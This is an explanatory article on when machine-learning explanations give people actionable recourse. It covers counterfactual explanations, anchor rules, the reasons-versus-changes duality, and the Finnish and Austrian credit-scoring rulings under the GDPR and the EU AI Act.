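# Actionable and unactionable explanations of machine-learning classifiers

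## What a rule explanation says and what a person can change

An explanation of an automated decision is actionable if the person who receives it can use it to get a different decision. Lenders, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to make or support decisions about people, and in some places the law requires them to explain unfavourable decisions. A loan applicant who is told that she has too many open debts can pay some off, but if she is told that she is too young, she can only wait. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) formally defines the underlying idea, which it calls recourse, as a person's ability to obtain the desired prediction from a fixed classifier through a change that is feasible for that person.

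The features an explanation mentions are a good but incomplete guide to whether it helps an applicant. An explanation that mentions her debts is usually more useful than one that mentions her age. But an explanation can mention only things she can change and still not help her, partly because of the logic of rules and partly because of how facts about people change.

### Rules, reason lists and counterfactual explanations

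A classifier is a model that assigns each case one label from a fixed set. Its inputs are features, such as a person's income or age. Its output is a prediction, such as "will repay" or "will not repay", which a lender can turn directly into an approval or a refusal. Developers supply past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure fits a function from the features to the labels. This function is sometimes short enough to read, but often it is far too large, and people need an explanation of the prediction that concerns them.

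A rule explanation has the form "if these conditions hold, the classifier gives this prediction". A sufficient rule is one whose conditions guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A reason list names the most important features ("income, number of open loans") without giving the direction or size of any change. A counterfactual explanation describes how the features would have to differ for the prediction to differ. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes this form for automated decisions and gives the example of an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 a year and learns that the lender would have offered it if the income had been £45,000.

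Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, illustrate the gap between these forms with an invented applicant, Alice. A bank rejects her mortgage application based on her income, credit score, education and age. "Credit score too low" explains the rejection but gives her no idea what to do next. A counterfactual explanation might show that she would have been approved with an extra $10,000 of income or a master's degree.

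If a rule is sufficient for refusal, an applicant who meets its conditions will be refused. Changing her situation so that she no longer meets one of them may not be enough to get her accepted, because another sufficient rule for refusal may still apply to her. The rule she received contains no information about whether one does.

### Immutable, mutable and actionable features

An immutable feature is one the person cannot change, such as place of birth. A mutable feature is one whose value can change, whether or not the person can change it. An actionable feature is a mutable feature that the person can change by their own action, within stated limits.

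*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) divides features into immutable ones, such as race, actionable ones, such as bank balance, and ones that are mutable but non-actionable, such as a credit score. The third class is needed because features influence one another. A person can't set their credit score directly, but it rises when they pay off debts or save more. If features had no influence on one another, a feature that nobody could act on would never change, and two classes, changeable and unchangeable, would be enough. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (Williams, Katakkar and colleagues, 2024) adopts the same division and lets a credit score change only along with the features that cause it.

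Another problem is that some features can change in only one direction. A person can earn a doctorate but cannot lose one. Ustun, Spangher and Liu call such a feature conditionally immutable, because whether it can change depends on its current value. Whether a person can change a feature can also depend on their other features. In an example from *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020), a person on a temporary visa cannot apply for credit, though a permanent resident can.

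Age is hard to classify because it increases every year but nobody chooses it. On the definitions above, it is mutable but not actionable. Verma and colleagues list it with income among the mutable features. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) hold it fixed when they consider what an applicant can do. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera let it increase and count waiting as an action, so a recommendation can include coming back a year later. The software requires someone to choose how to treat age, and that choice affects the advice people get.

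Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023), in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, describe a package for the Julia programming language that offers four settings for each feature:

- both directions, which is the default;
- up only, as for age;
- down only, as for the time left before a deadline;
- none, as for ethnicity.

With the default setting, a search for a counterfactual explanation may produce one that requires an older client to become younger. Setting age to "up only" prevents this, but clients still can't act on their age. The package's developers used this setting on credit data for ten people whom their model would refuse, and most of the resulting explanations required a higher income and a higher age. *ElliCE (2026)*, a more recent method, replaces the one-way settings with permitted ranges, which can also express rules such as "education may not fall" and "debt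 may not rise."

None of the four settings suits a credit score. "Both directions" allows the software to advise an applicant to raise the score directly, while "None" keeps the score fixed even when the applicant pays off the debts that keep it low. The software needs a way to link features, and the Python library *reachml*, available on PyPI, has one. In its worked example, the user marks age as non-actionable, lets the number of years since a person's last default rise by at most one, and links the two so that age rises by the same amount. For a 32-year-old whose last default was five years ago, the library lists six reachable profiles: three types of job at age 32 with five years elapsed, and the same three at age 33 with six.

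Features that a person can change directly may be scarce in research datasets. In *Towards Feasible Counterfactual Explanations*, Salimi, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023) sorted the 131 features of six datasets from health, education and finance. They judged that a person could change 9 directly and 72 only by acting on something else, such as cutting expenses to raise discretionary income. They classed the other 50 as immutable. In the loan-approval dataset, they judged 4 of the 67 features to be directly changeable.

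These counts rest on the researchers' judgement, and people can reasonably disagree with it. When Salimi and colleagues later tested explanations on volunteers, one objected that moving from owning a home to renting would mean selling the house. The same change might be easy for another applicant. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability (2026)* studies limits that differ between individuals, whereas much of the earlier work set the same limits for everyone. Strictly, a feature is actionable only for a particular person. The formal version of this idea is the action set, which contains all the changes that are feasible for a given person.

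### A lender and three applicants

Suppose a lender approves an applicant only if she has an income of at least 40,000, at most 2 open loans and no past default. "Past default" means a default at any time, so it is immutable. (If the lender counted only defaults in the last five years, the feature could change as time passed.) Income and the number of open loans are actionable, assuming each applicant could earn at least 40,000 and pay off loans. Three people apply, and the lender refuses them all.

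| Applicant | Past default | Income | Open loans | Conditions not met | Feasible change that leads to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 50,000 | 1 | No past default | None |
| B | No | 30,000 | 4 | Income; open loans | Raise income to at least 40,000 and cut open loans to 2 or fewer |
| C | Yes | 30,000 | 1 | No past default; income | None |

This classifier has three sufficient rules for refusal, each with a single condition: a past default, an income below 40,000, or more than 2 open loans. The lender approves every applicant who meets none of these conditions.

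Only the default rule applies to A. It fully explains the refusal but shows no way to change it. A's prediction is fixed, meaning that no change A could feasibly make would alter it.

Both rules that fit B concern actionable features, but either rule alone would mislead B. If B receives only the income rule, finds a better job and reapplies with an income of 45,000 and four loans still open, the lender refuses again. Combining the rules does not fully solve the problem. "If income is below 40,000 and there are more than 2 open loans, the prediction is refusal" is true, but B can make it inapplicable by changing either feature, while approval requires changing both.

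C is worse off than A or B. The income rule is true of C and concerns something C can change, so C might spend two years raising their income to 40,000 and be refused again. A cannot change the prediction either, but A's rule did not suggest that A could.

The income rule has the same wording for B, for C, and for an applicant with an income of 30,000, one open loan and a clean record, who would need no other guidance. Classifying the features in a rule therefore cannot show whether the rule will help the person who reads it.

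### A test of actionability

The test has to refer to the person and the prediction as well as the features. An explanation is actionable for a person if it identifies a feasible change that yields the desired prediction. A counterfactual explanation such as "with an income of 40,000 and 2 open loans, you would have received the loan" passes for B. The income rule fails for B because the change it suggests is not enough to get the loan, and it fails for C because no feasible change exists. The reason list "income, number of open loans" includes the right features for B but not how much to change them, so on a strict reading it fails too, though B might guess the right amounts.

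Counterfactual explanations are not automatically actionable. "With no past default and an income of 40,000, you would have received the loan" is correct for C, but C cannot follow it because a past default cannot be undone. Wachter and colleagues mentioned mutability as something to consider when choosing among counterfactual explanations, but did not include it in their definition. The survey by Karimi and colleagues has a clearer example, in which the United States denies a doctoral student from the Middle East a visa to attend a conference. Another student with the same field and academic record, but born elsewhere, very likely got the visa. This comparison is realistic and explains a good deal, but the student cannot change where they were born.

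The test takes the classifier as it stands, so good advice can fail if the lender raises its income threshold next month, a problem Verma and colleagues acknowledge for counterfactual explanations generally. The test is also stricter than much ordinary usage. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable (2026)* reports that the field commonly defines an actionable explanation as one that helps a person understand the changes needed for a different outcome. The income rule might satisfy that definition for B, who does need a higher income. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) say that the notion remains vague and that researchers have called their techniques actionable based on intuition, and they propose a seven-item questionnaire as a remedy. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI (2026)* is much broader, listing 60 things a user may do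 in response to an explanation, 30 of them changes in the user's own state of mind. By that standard even A's rule prompts an action, since A can give up on this lender and try another. The narrower test suits the question of whether someone can use an explanation to get the decision they want from the classifier that refused them.

Wachter and colleagues distinguish three aims of explanation: understanding a decision, contesting it, and learning what would change it in future. Only the last requires a feasible change. If A never defaulted and the lender has confused A with somebody else, the default rule shows A which entry to correct. Cheon and colleagues list this kind of correction among the purposes of American credit-refusal notices, along with revealing that a protected characteristic influenced the prediction. Even when the entry is correct, an applicant may have grounds to contest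 the decision if she thinks the lender should not be using that feature. Explanations also help the people who audit and repair models. Verma and colleagues describe an image classifier that labelled a husky a wolf because there was snow in the background. An explanation technique revealed this fault, which the developers could act on.

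## Two European credit refusals and the explanations the applicants were owed

Applicants can contest a decision even if they cannot change any of the features behind it, as in a credit refusal in Finland. In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated rural area tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, published by AlgorithmWatch, reports that when he asked for the reasons, the company first replied that it did not have to give any. It later explained that it had relied on a rating from a credit scoring service, which combined data from several databases. The company agreed that such a rating can differ considerably from an applicant's own profile and may seem unfair.

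Svea Ekonomi had looked at its own records, at a register of payment defaults, and at the score. The man had no defaults in either set of records, which left the score, and the score depended on his sex, mother tongue, age and place of residence. The scoring system used population data to calculate what share of each group had a poor credit history, and it gave fewer points to groups with more bad records. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Finland's Swedish speakers. The company did not look into the man's income or finances, and the application did not ask about them. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, add that this kind of credit is tied to a single online purchase, which makes detailed background checks difficult. (They describe the scoring system as the company's own, whereas AlgorithmWatch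 attributes it to an outside provider.)

The man would have met the company's criteria if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. He could not act on either fact, and the usual improvements would not have helped, because his payment record was already clean and the system ignored income. He could have moved to a town, where residents scored better, but it is unclear whether this would have raised his score enough, and few people would move house to buy building materials on credit.

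### The tribunal's decision

Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year, failed to reach a settlement, and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The tribunal ruled against the company on 21 March 2018, in decision 216/2017.

The company argued that different treatment is lawful if it has an acceptable objective and uses proportionate means. According to Sargeant and Magnusson, the tribunal accepted the objective, since checking whether customers can repay is a legitimate part of the business of lending. But the tribunal took assessing creditworthiness to mean assessing the individual's own credit behaviour, credit history, income and assets. Svea Ekonomi had relied solely on probabilities drawn from other people's behaviour. The tribunal thought the company should have considered factors such as the man's income, spending, debts,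 assets and type of employment.

It then examined the four features one by one:

- Sex could not be a legitimate feature, because EU law forbids its use as an actuarial factor in financial services.
- Using mother tongue would in practice separate people along ethnic lines, and it also put minorities whose first language was neither Finnish nor Swedish at a disadvantage.
- On place of residence, the company had not shown that general data about an area's residents reveal anything about one resident's ability to repay.
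- Age was not justified here, though the tribunal accepted that it might be when a lender assesses young people.

*Algorithms in credit scoring*, from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, describes the finding as direct multiple discrimination, meaning less favourable treatment on several protected grounds at once. The tribunal banned the practice and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros to enforce the ban. The company's country manager objected that no outside body should define a lender's criteria. The company announced an appeal but never filed one, so the decision became final.

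In a statement published by Equinet, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, called it the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending. She added that the procedure was not unusual and that, as far as her office knew, other lenders also scored applicants without assessing their individual solvency.

### A separate complaint about an upper age limit

A second Finnish case against Svea Ekonomi is easy to confuse with this one. According to GDPR Register, a compliance software vendor, it began with an 83-year-old man who had also bought building supplies. He complained to a different official, the Data Protection Ombudsman, under a different law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

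*The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (European Data Protection Board, 2019) describes the ombudsman's order about an upper age limit for credit. The ombudsman found the limit unacceptable under Finland's Credit Information Act because age alone does not describe a person's solvency or willingness to pay. The automated process had not considered the applicant's financial position. The ombudsman told the company to change how it assessed creditworthiness and to explain to the complainant the logic of the automated decision, its role in the refusal and its consequences for him. In an inquiry he had opened on his own initiative, he also found that the company's general notices did not describe its logic well enough for applicants to understand the grounds for a decision.

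An upper age limit is a sufficient rule for refusal with a single condition. It is harsher than a minimum age because an applicant who is over the limit moves further from approval every year, so the prediction is fixed even if the software counts waiting as an action. "You are above our age limit" would have been a complete explanation and exactly what the ombudsman needed to know, although it would have given the applicant nothing to change.

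### What immutable features are good for

"Had you been a woman, you would have received the credit" fails the previous section's test of actionability, but it is useless only if the applicant's sole aim is a different prediction from the same classifier. A person who contests a decision wants the lender to change the classifier or set the decision aside, so what matters is whether the lender was entitled to use the feature. Other people may also need such an explanation. For example, a judge who receives a prediction about a prisoner may want to know that it rests on something the prisoner cannot change.

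The sentence about the woman matters legally because it closely resembles a test that courts already use. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that in British law, direct discrimination requires a causal link between the protected characteristic and the less favourable treatment. The factual part of that test is whether the person would have received the same decision but for the characteristic, and a counterfactual explanation that changes only the applicant's sex answers it. The lender's motives are irrelevant, and British law generally allows no justification for direct discrimination. Finnish law is similar in many respects, but the tribunal did consider a justification. The counterfactual established that the company had treated the man differently because of his sex and language, and the tribunal then rejected the company's justification.

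Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made the general case for this use in their 2017 paper. If changing a person's race in a counterfactual explanation changes the prediction, the model's treatment of that person depends on race, and the person has evidence to contest it without understanding how the model works. They also pointed out that a counterfactual explanation that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because another explanation of the same refusal might change it.

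That asymmetry is a problem for software that searches only for actionable changes. If a developer sets sex and mother tongue to "none", as the package described by Altmeyer and colleagues allows, the search cannot produce the explanation that mattered most in the Finnish case. Any result would be advice to move to a town or to come back when older. That advice might be correct, but the applicant would have no reason to suspect that the lender had marked him down for being a man. The setting is sensible when the aim is recourse. A lender that also wants applicants to be able to contest decisions has to run the search again with the immutable features free to vary, and present the two results separately.

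This defence of immutable features has limits, because an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if there are grounds to contest it, and much unfair treatment is lawful. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a lender that rejects an applicant for using an Android phone rather than an iPhone. Many people would think this unfair, but British law does not forbid it, because spending habits and income are not protected characteristics. Age is a protected characteristic in Britain, but financial firms there may use it to price risk. Applicant A, whom the invented lender refused over a past default, would have little to contest if the default really happened, since the Finnish tribunal considered credit history a proper subject of assessment.

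Features that stand in for protected ones are even harder to deal with. A postcode may be a good guide to flood risk for a home insurer, but in a university application it may be little more than a substitute for race or social class. An explanation that mentions only the postcode does not show how it was used.

The Finnish applicant also had to rely on an official investigation, which lasted more than a year, for evidence the company did not give him when he asked. Since May 2018, the GDPR has allowed people subject to certain automated decisions to demand an explanation directly from the organisation responsible. An Austrian case has since clarified what they can expect to receive.

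### A ten-euro telephone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided the Austrian case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), in 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused to enter into or extend a contract costing 10 euros a month with a customer, whom the court calls CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she was not creditworthy enough.

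Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide that information. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more than it already had. It had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that these disclosures did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score.

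That decision became final, but the company disclosed nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declined to do so, saying the company had already done enough. CK then sued the council in the Vienna Administrative Court. The court noticed that, according to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, even though she had been refused on an assessment that she could not afford 10 euros a month.

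The court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. In the expert's view, the minimum was:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data for a factor receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the company's account. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this, and what should happen if some of it was a trade secret.

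The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that a person may require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. Neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The company must explain its system even if the system is complex. If CK's real profile differed from the one she had seen, the company had to explain the difference.

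The court held that a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side. Austria could not keep a general rule that denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The court also suggested that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in the data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the court did not use the term.

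### Whether the explanation has to be actionable

The judgment does not require an actionable explanation. The passage about varying the data describes one way to satisfy the GDPR, which the national court may accept, and it is not limited to data that the person can change. The data at issue included CK's date of birth and sex. If Dun & Bradstreet had told her how her score would have differed if she were ten years older, or a man, it could have met the suggested standard without giving her anything she could act on. The court also did not require a company to tell people whether any feasible change would be enough, so an accurate statement about income could still mislead someone like applicant C.

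The wording of the GDPR offers some support for a more demanding reading. The court noted that the Dutch and Portuguese versions use words closer to "useful" than to "meaningful", and it treated the different language versions as complementary. But it held that when a decision is based solely on automated processing, the main purpose of the right to information is to help people exercise their rights under Article 22(3) to express their view of the decision and contest it. Those rights do not include learning how to obtain a better decision next time.

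The judgment still requires more than a list of reasons like those in American credit refusal letters. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the duty as letting people understand which of their data the company used and how it used them. A list of reasons covers only which data were used. An explanation in the suggested form has to show how far different data would have changed the result, so it will sometimes be actionable by accident. For example, if the feature is an unpaid bill, an explanation written to help the person contest the refusal also shows them what to pay.

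The expert's list would have been more useful for recourse in one respect, because its intervals show how much a person's data must change to affect the score at all. With the formula and the pass mark as well, a technically able applicant could calculate which changes would be enough. Most people could not do that calculation, which is a fair reason to reject a formula as an explanation. But a short replacement may leave out the thresholds, and the judgment does not require a company to include them.

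### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, contains a further right to an explanation. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the article's current text. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

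Article 86 mainly adds coverage of decisions in which a human takes part. The right that CK relied on applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 doesn't have that condition, so it could cover a refusal by a loan officer who looked at a score and then made up her own mind. The duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, such as the lender, not on the company that built it.

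Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that this may limit its practical effect. Neither Article 86 nor the GDPR is concerned with recourse. A lender could describe the main elements of a refusal without mentioning any change the applicant could make. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, also presents it as a means of contestation, arguing in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

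On paper, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date that Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. The text from the Council of the European Union (2026) moves Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, but it does not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Article 86 therefore falls under the general starting date, which is still 2 August 2026 in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

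In practice a refused borrower probably cannot rely on Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) points out. Whether this prevents reliance on Article 86 is arguable, because the article refers to the list in Annex III, which anyone can already consult. A second obstacle is the amended Article 111, which exempts the operators of high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed date unless the design of those systems changes significantly from that date, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Every credit model now in use falls into that older group. The Commission's timeline has no entry for Article 86 that would resolve the question.

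On this reading, a private lender's existing scoring model could stay outside Article 86 even after 2 December 2027, as long as its design stays largely unchanged. The GDPR has no comparable exemption for older models, so an applicant refused automatically by such a model can still ask for the kind of explanation that CK was owed.

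## Anchor rules for income, loan and re-arrest predictions

A company that must explain a complex model concisely, as the Court of Justice required of Dun & Bradstreet, can give a customer a short rule that accounts for the model's prediction about them. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the best-known method for finding such rules. The software needs no access to the inside of the model. It submits many altered versions of one case, records the predictions, and searches for a few conditions under which the prediction almost always stays the same. In one of the paper's examples, a model that rates reviews almost always predicts "positive" when the words "not" and "bad" both appear.

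### Precision, coverage and the search for a rule

Let f be the classifier, x the case to explain, and R a rule whose conditions x meets. The method compares x with other cases, each called z. For data in tables, Ribeiro and colleagues build these from a set of past cases. To test a rule, they hold the features in its conditions in place and copy all the other features from one past row. Two quantities then describe the rule:

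precision(R) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z meets R )

coverage(R) = P( z meets R )

The precision of a rule R is the share of cases meeting R that get the same prediction as x. Its coverage is the share of all cases that meet R. R is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ, which the researchers set at 0.95. Nobody can compute the exact precision for a large model, so the software estimates it from samples and accepts R only if precision(R) ≥ τ with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is 0.05. Among the rules that pass, it selects the one with the largest coverage.

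The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so the software builds them up gradually:

1. It starts with an empty rule, which every case meets.
2. It forms candidates by adding one more condition that is true of x.
3. It estimates the candidates' precision, drawing extra samples only for those that are hard to tell apart.
4. It keeps the ten most precise candidates.
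5. If any of them is an anchor with more coverage than the best anchor so far, it records that one.
6. It goes back to step 2 with the ten candidates, discards any extension that covers no more cases than the recorded anchor, and stops when none are left.

The sampling in step 3 uses an algorithm for "multi-armed bandits", the problem of finding the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. The search always ends, because a rule that lists all of a person's values always qualifies.

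The invented lender refused applicant C, who has a past default, an income of 30,000 and one open loan. Suppose that a tenth of all applicants have defaulted, half earn less than 40,000, four fifths have at most two open loans, and these three traits are independent. The first round produces three candidate rules.

| Candidate rule for refusal | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Past default | 10% | 100% |
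| Income below 40,000 | 50% | 100% |
| At most 2 open loans | 80% | 55% |

Two of these are anchors, and the software records the income rule because it covers more people. Adding a condition to any candidate brings its coverage to 40% or less, so the search stops. C therefore receives the income rule, which would lead C to earn more money without changing the prediction. Similar results are likely with other numbers, because the search favours rules that cover many applicants, low incomes are usually more common than defaults, and no step of the search takes account of what C can change.

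### Six published rules

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated the method with three models, each made of 400 small decision trees. The first used census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The second predicted whether people released from prison would be re-arrested, and the third whether loans on the Lending Club website would go bad through late payment or default. The paper gives two rules for each model. The last column below applies the definitions of immutable, mutable and actionable features to each rule's conditions.

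| Prediction | Conditions | What the person could change |
|---|---|---|
| Income of $50,000 or less | No capital gain or loss; never married | Both, in principle |
| Income above $50,000 | Country is US; married; works more than 45 hours a week | Working hours and marital status |
| Not re-arrested | No priors; no prison violations; crime not against property | Nothing for the better: priors and violations can only accumulate |
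| Re-arrested | Male; black; 1 to 5 priors; not married; crime not against property | Marital status |
| Bad loan | FICO credit score of 649 or less | The score, but only through other features |
| Good loan | FICO score from 649 to 699; loan of $5,400 to $10,000 | The loan amount directly; the score only indirectly |

The re-arrest rule has five conditions, and the man could improve only his marital status. He would also fall outside the rule if he acquired a sixth prior. That would hardly help him, but the rule doesn't exclude the possibility, because an anchor gives no information about cases that fail its conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about the review model, whose prediction the reader can't tell if "not" or "bad" is missing. They judged the re-arrest model unfair for bail decisions because race and gender featured so prominently in the rule, so the immutable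 conditions were the informative ones, as in the Finnish credit case.

Both conditions of the low-income rule are mutable, but the rule is still poor advice because someone who marries might get a different prediction without earning more.

The loan amount is the most practical condition in the table, and it appears in a rule for a good prediction. This is no coincidence, because a rule for the desired prediction gives applicants conditions to aim for. Someone with a score of 680 who wants to borrow $15,000 can use the good-loan rule as a target and ask for $10,000 instead. Applicants who ask why they were refused get a rule for refusal, which describes only the conditions they need to get out of.

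### What the user study tested

Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME, an earlier method of theirs that gives each important feature a positive or negative weight. They tested both on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For the income and re-arrest models, the students looked at ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation, then a second. At each stage they guessed the model's predictions for ten new people, and could answer "I don't know".

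After one anchor for the income model, all of the students' guesses were right, compared with 68% with LIME and 55% with no explanation. They took 13 seconds a guess, compared with 28 with LIME, but guessed in only 43% of the cases, compared with 89% with LIME. After a second explanation of the income model, LIME was slightly more accurate, at 90% to 87%. For the re-arrest model, the two methods tied at 98% accuracy after one explanation, and anchors led by 96% to 73% after two. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

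The study is good evidence that people can tell when an anchor applies and what the model will then predict. It did not test whether they could obtain a different prediction, for themselves or anyone else, and people who can predict a model's output may not know how to change it. A student who has learned that the lender refuses everyone with an income below 40,000 will correctly predict C's refusal, but may still advise C to find a better job, even though the rule does not show that a higher income would get C the loan.

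Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, distinguish between "Why did the model predict this?", which is answered by conditions that keep the prediction in place, and "Why did it not predict something else?", which is answered by a difference that would alter it. An anchor answers the first question, but it still has one practical use for applicants, which is to rule out wasted effort. As long as C's income stays below 40,000, paying off the remaining loan will not change the prediction.

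### What follows from a sufficient rule

An anchor with a precision of exactly 100% over all possible cases is a sufficient rule. To see what an applicant can infer from it, we can define a profile as a set of feature values, and a reachable profile as one the applicant can get to by a feasible change. The prediction is fixed if the classifier refuses every reachable profile.

If every condition of a sufficient rule for refusal concerns an immutable feature, then every profile the applicant can reach has the same values for those features and also meets the rule. The classifier refuses them all, so the prediction is fixed. Applicant A is in this position. The same is true when a feature can change but no feasible change breaks the condition. For example, an applicant who is already over an upper age limit will stay over it.

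If two sufficient rules for refusal apply to an applicant, as they do to B, a change that stops only one from applying still leads to refusal. To be approved, an applicant must meet none of the sufficient rules for refusal, including those that did not apply at the start. If an applicant with a low income and two open loans takes out a third to pay for a training course, the income rule may stop applying and the loans rule may start to apply.

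C can break the income rule, but the default rule, which C has not seen, would keep the prediction the same. Checking the income rule more carefully would therefore not help C. A true rule about an actionable feature can still mislead the person who receives it.

### The duality of reasons and changes

A general theorem connects the rules that hold a prediction in place with the changes that would alter it. It concerns two kinds of feature sets for a given person:

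- A sufficient reason is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, and from which no feature can be dropped.
- A minimal change is a set of features that can alter the prediction if they take suitable new values while all others stay the same, and from which, again, no feature can be dropped.

A set "hits" a collection of sets if it shares at least one member with each of them, and it is a "smallest" such set if removing any member would leave some set in the collection unhit. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the minimal changes are exactly the smallest sets that hit every sufficient reason, and that the sufficient reasons are exactly the smallest sets that hit every minimal change.

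They derived this from Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults, but the core of the proof is short. If a sufficient reason and a minimal change had no feature in common, the person could make the change while keeping every value in the reason. The change would alter the prediction, but the reason guarantees that the prediction stays the same, which is a contradiction. In the other direction, if a set of features includes at least one from every sufficient reason, the features outside the set cannot contain a complete reason. Their values therefore do not guarantee the prediction, so some new values for the features inside the set must alter it.

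For the three applicants the theorem gives the following.

| Applicant | Sufficient reasons for refusal | Minimal changes | Can the applicant make one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | {default} | {default} | No |
| B | {income}, {loans} | {income, loans} | Yes |
| C | {default}, {income} | {default, income} | No |

B has two reasons with one feature each, so the only minimal change contains both features. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) gives an example of the opposite pattern, with a single sufficient reason made up of education, marital status, occupation and relationship. There are then four minimal changes, each with one feature. Several short rules are harder to escape than one long rule, because if the long rule is the only one, breaking any of its conditions in the right way is enough.

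Ribeiro and colleagues show a man whose predicted probability of earning more than $50,000 was 0.57, so close to the boundary that almost any change to his data would flip the prediction. His anchor had nine conditions. A refused applicant in the same position would receive the longest and least readable rule, even though many different changes would lead to acceptance.

A sufficient reason is easy to miss even in a tiny model. Ignatiev and colleagues use a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip an item. The person skips anything long, reads short items in new threads, and reads short follow-ups only from authors they know. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, the paper gives {length, thread} as the only sufficient reason for "reads". But {length, author} is also sufficient, since the person reads short items by known authors in any thread. If this second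 reason is left out, the theorem wrongly implies that changing the thread alone could alter the prediction. The correct minimal changes are {length} and {thread, author}.

The theorem also completes the argument about A. Suppose a person can set their changeable features to any values. If every minimal change includes an immutable feature, then by the theorem some sufficient reason consists entirely of immutable features. The prediction is therefore fixed exactly when such a reason exists. In practice, there are limits on how far people can change these features. For someone who could never earn more than 35,000, the income rule is as final as the default rule is for C.

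*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) includes the related result that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal change. A complete collection of reasons therefore involves the same features as a complete collection of changes, grouped differently. An applicant who receives one rule gets only one group of features, and the grouping determines whether they need to change one feature or several.

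A person also needs to know which values to change the features to. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define explanations that give the new values and the features that must stay as they are. These explanations guarantee the new prediction whatever values the remaining features take. B's explanation would be to raise income to 40,000, cut open loans to 2 and keep a clean record, which is a sufficient rule for approval that starts from B's own situation. The researchers computed such explanations for 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets. For models built from decision trees, the median explanation changed one feature and held seven in place, and computing an explanation took about two seconds on average. However, the definition allows any feature to change, so A could receive a mathematically guaranteed explanation that requires having no past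 default.

### Why 95% precision does not prove a fixed prediction

The derivations above need sufficient rules. Anchors are normally not sufficient, because up to 5% of the cases that meet an anchor may get a different prediction.

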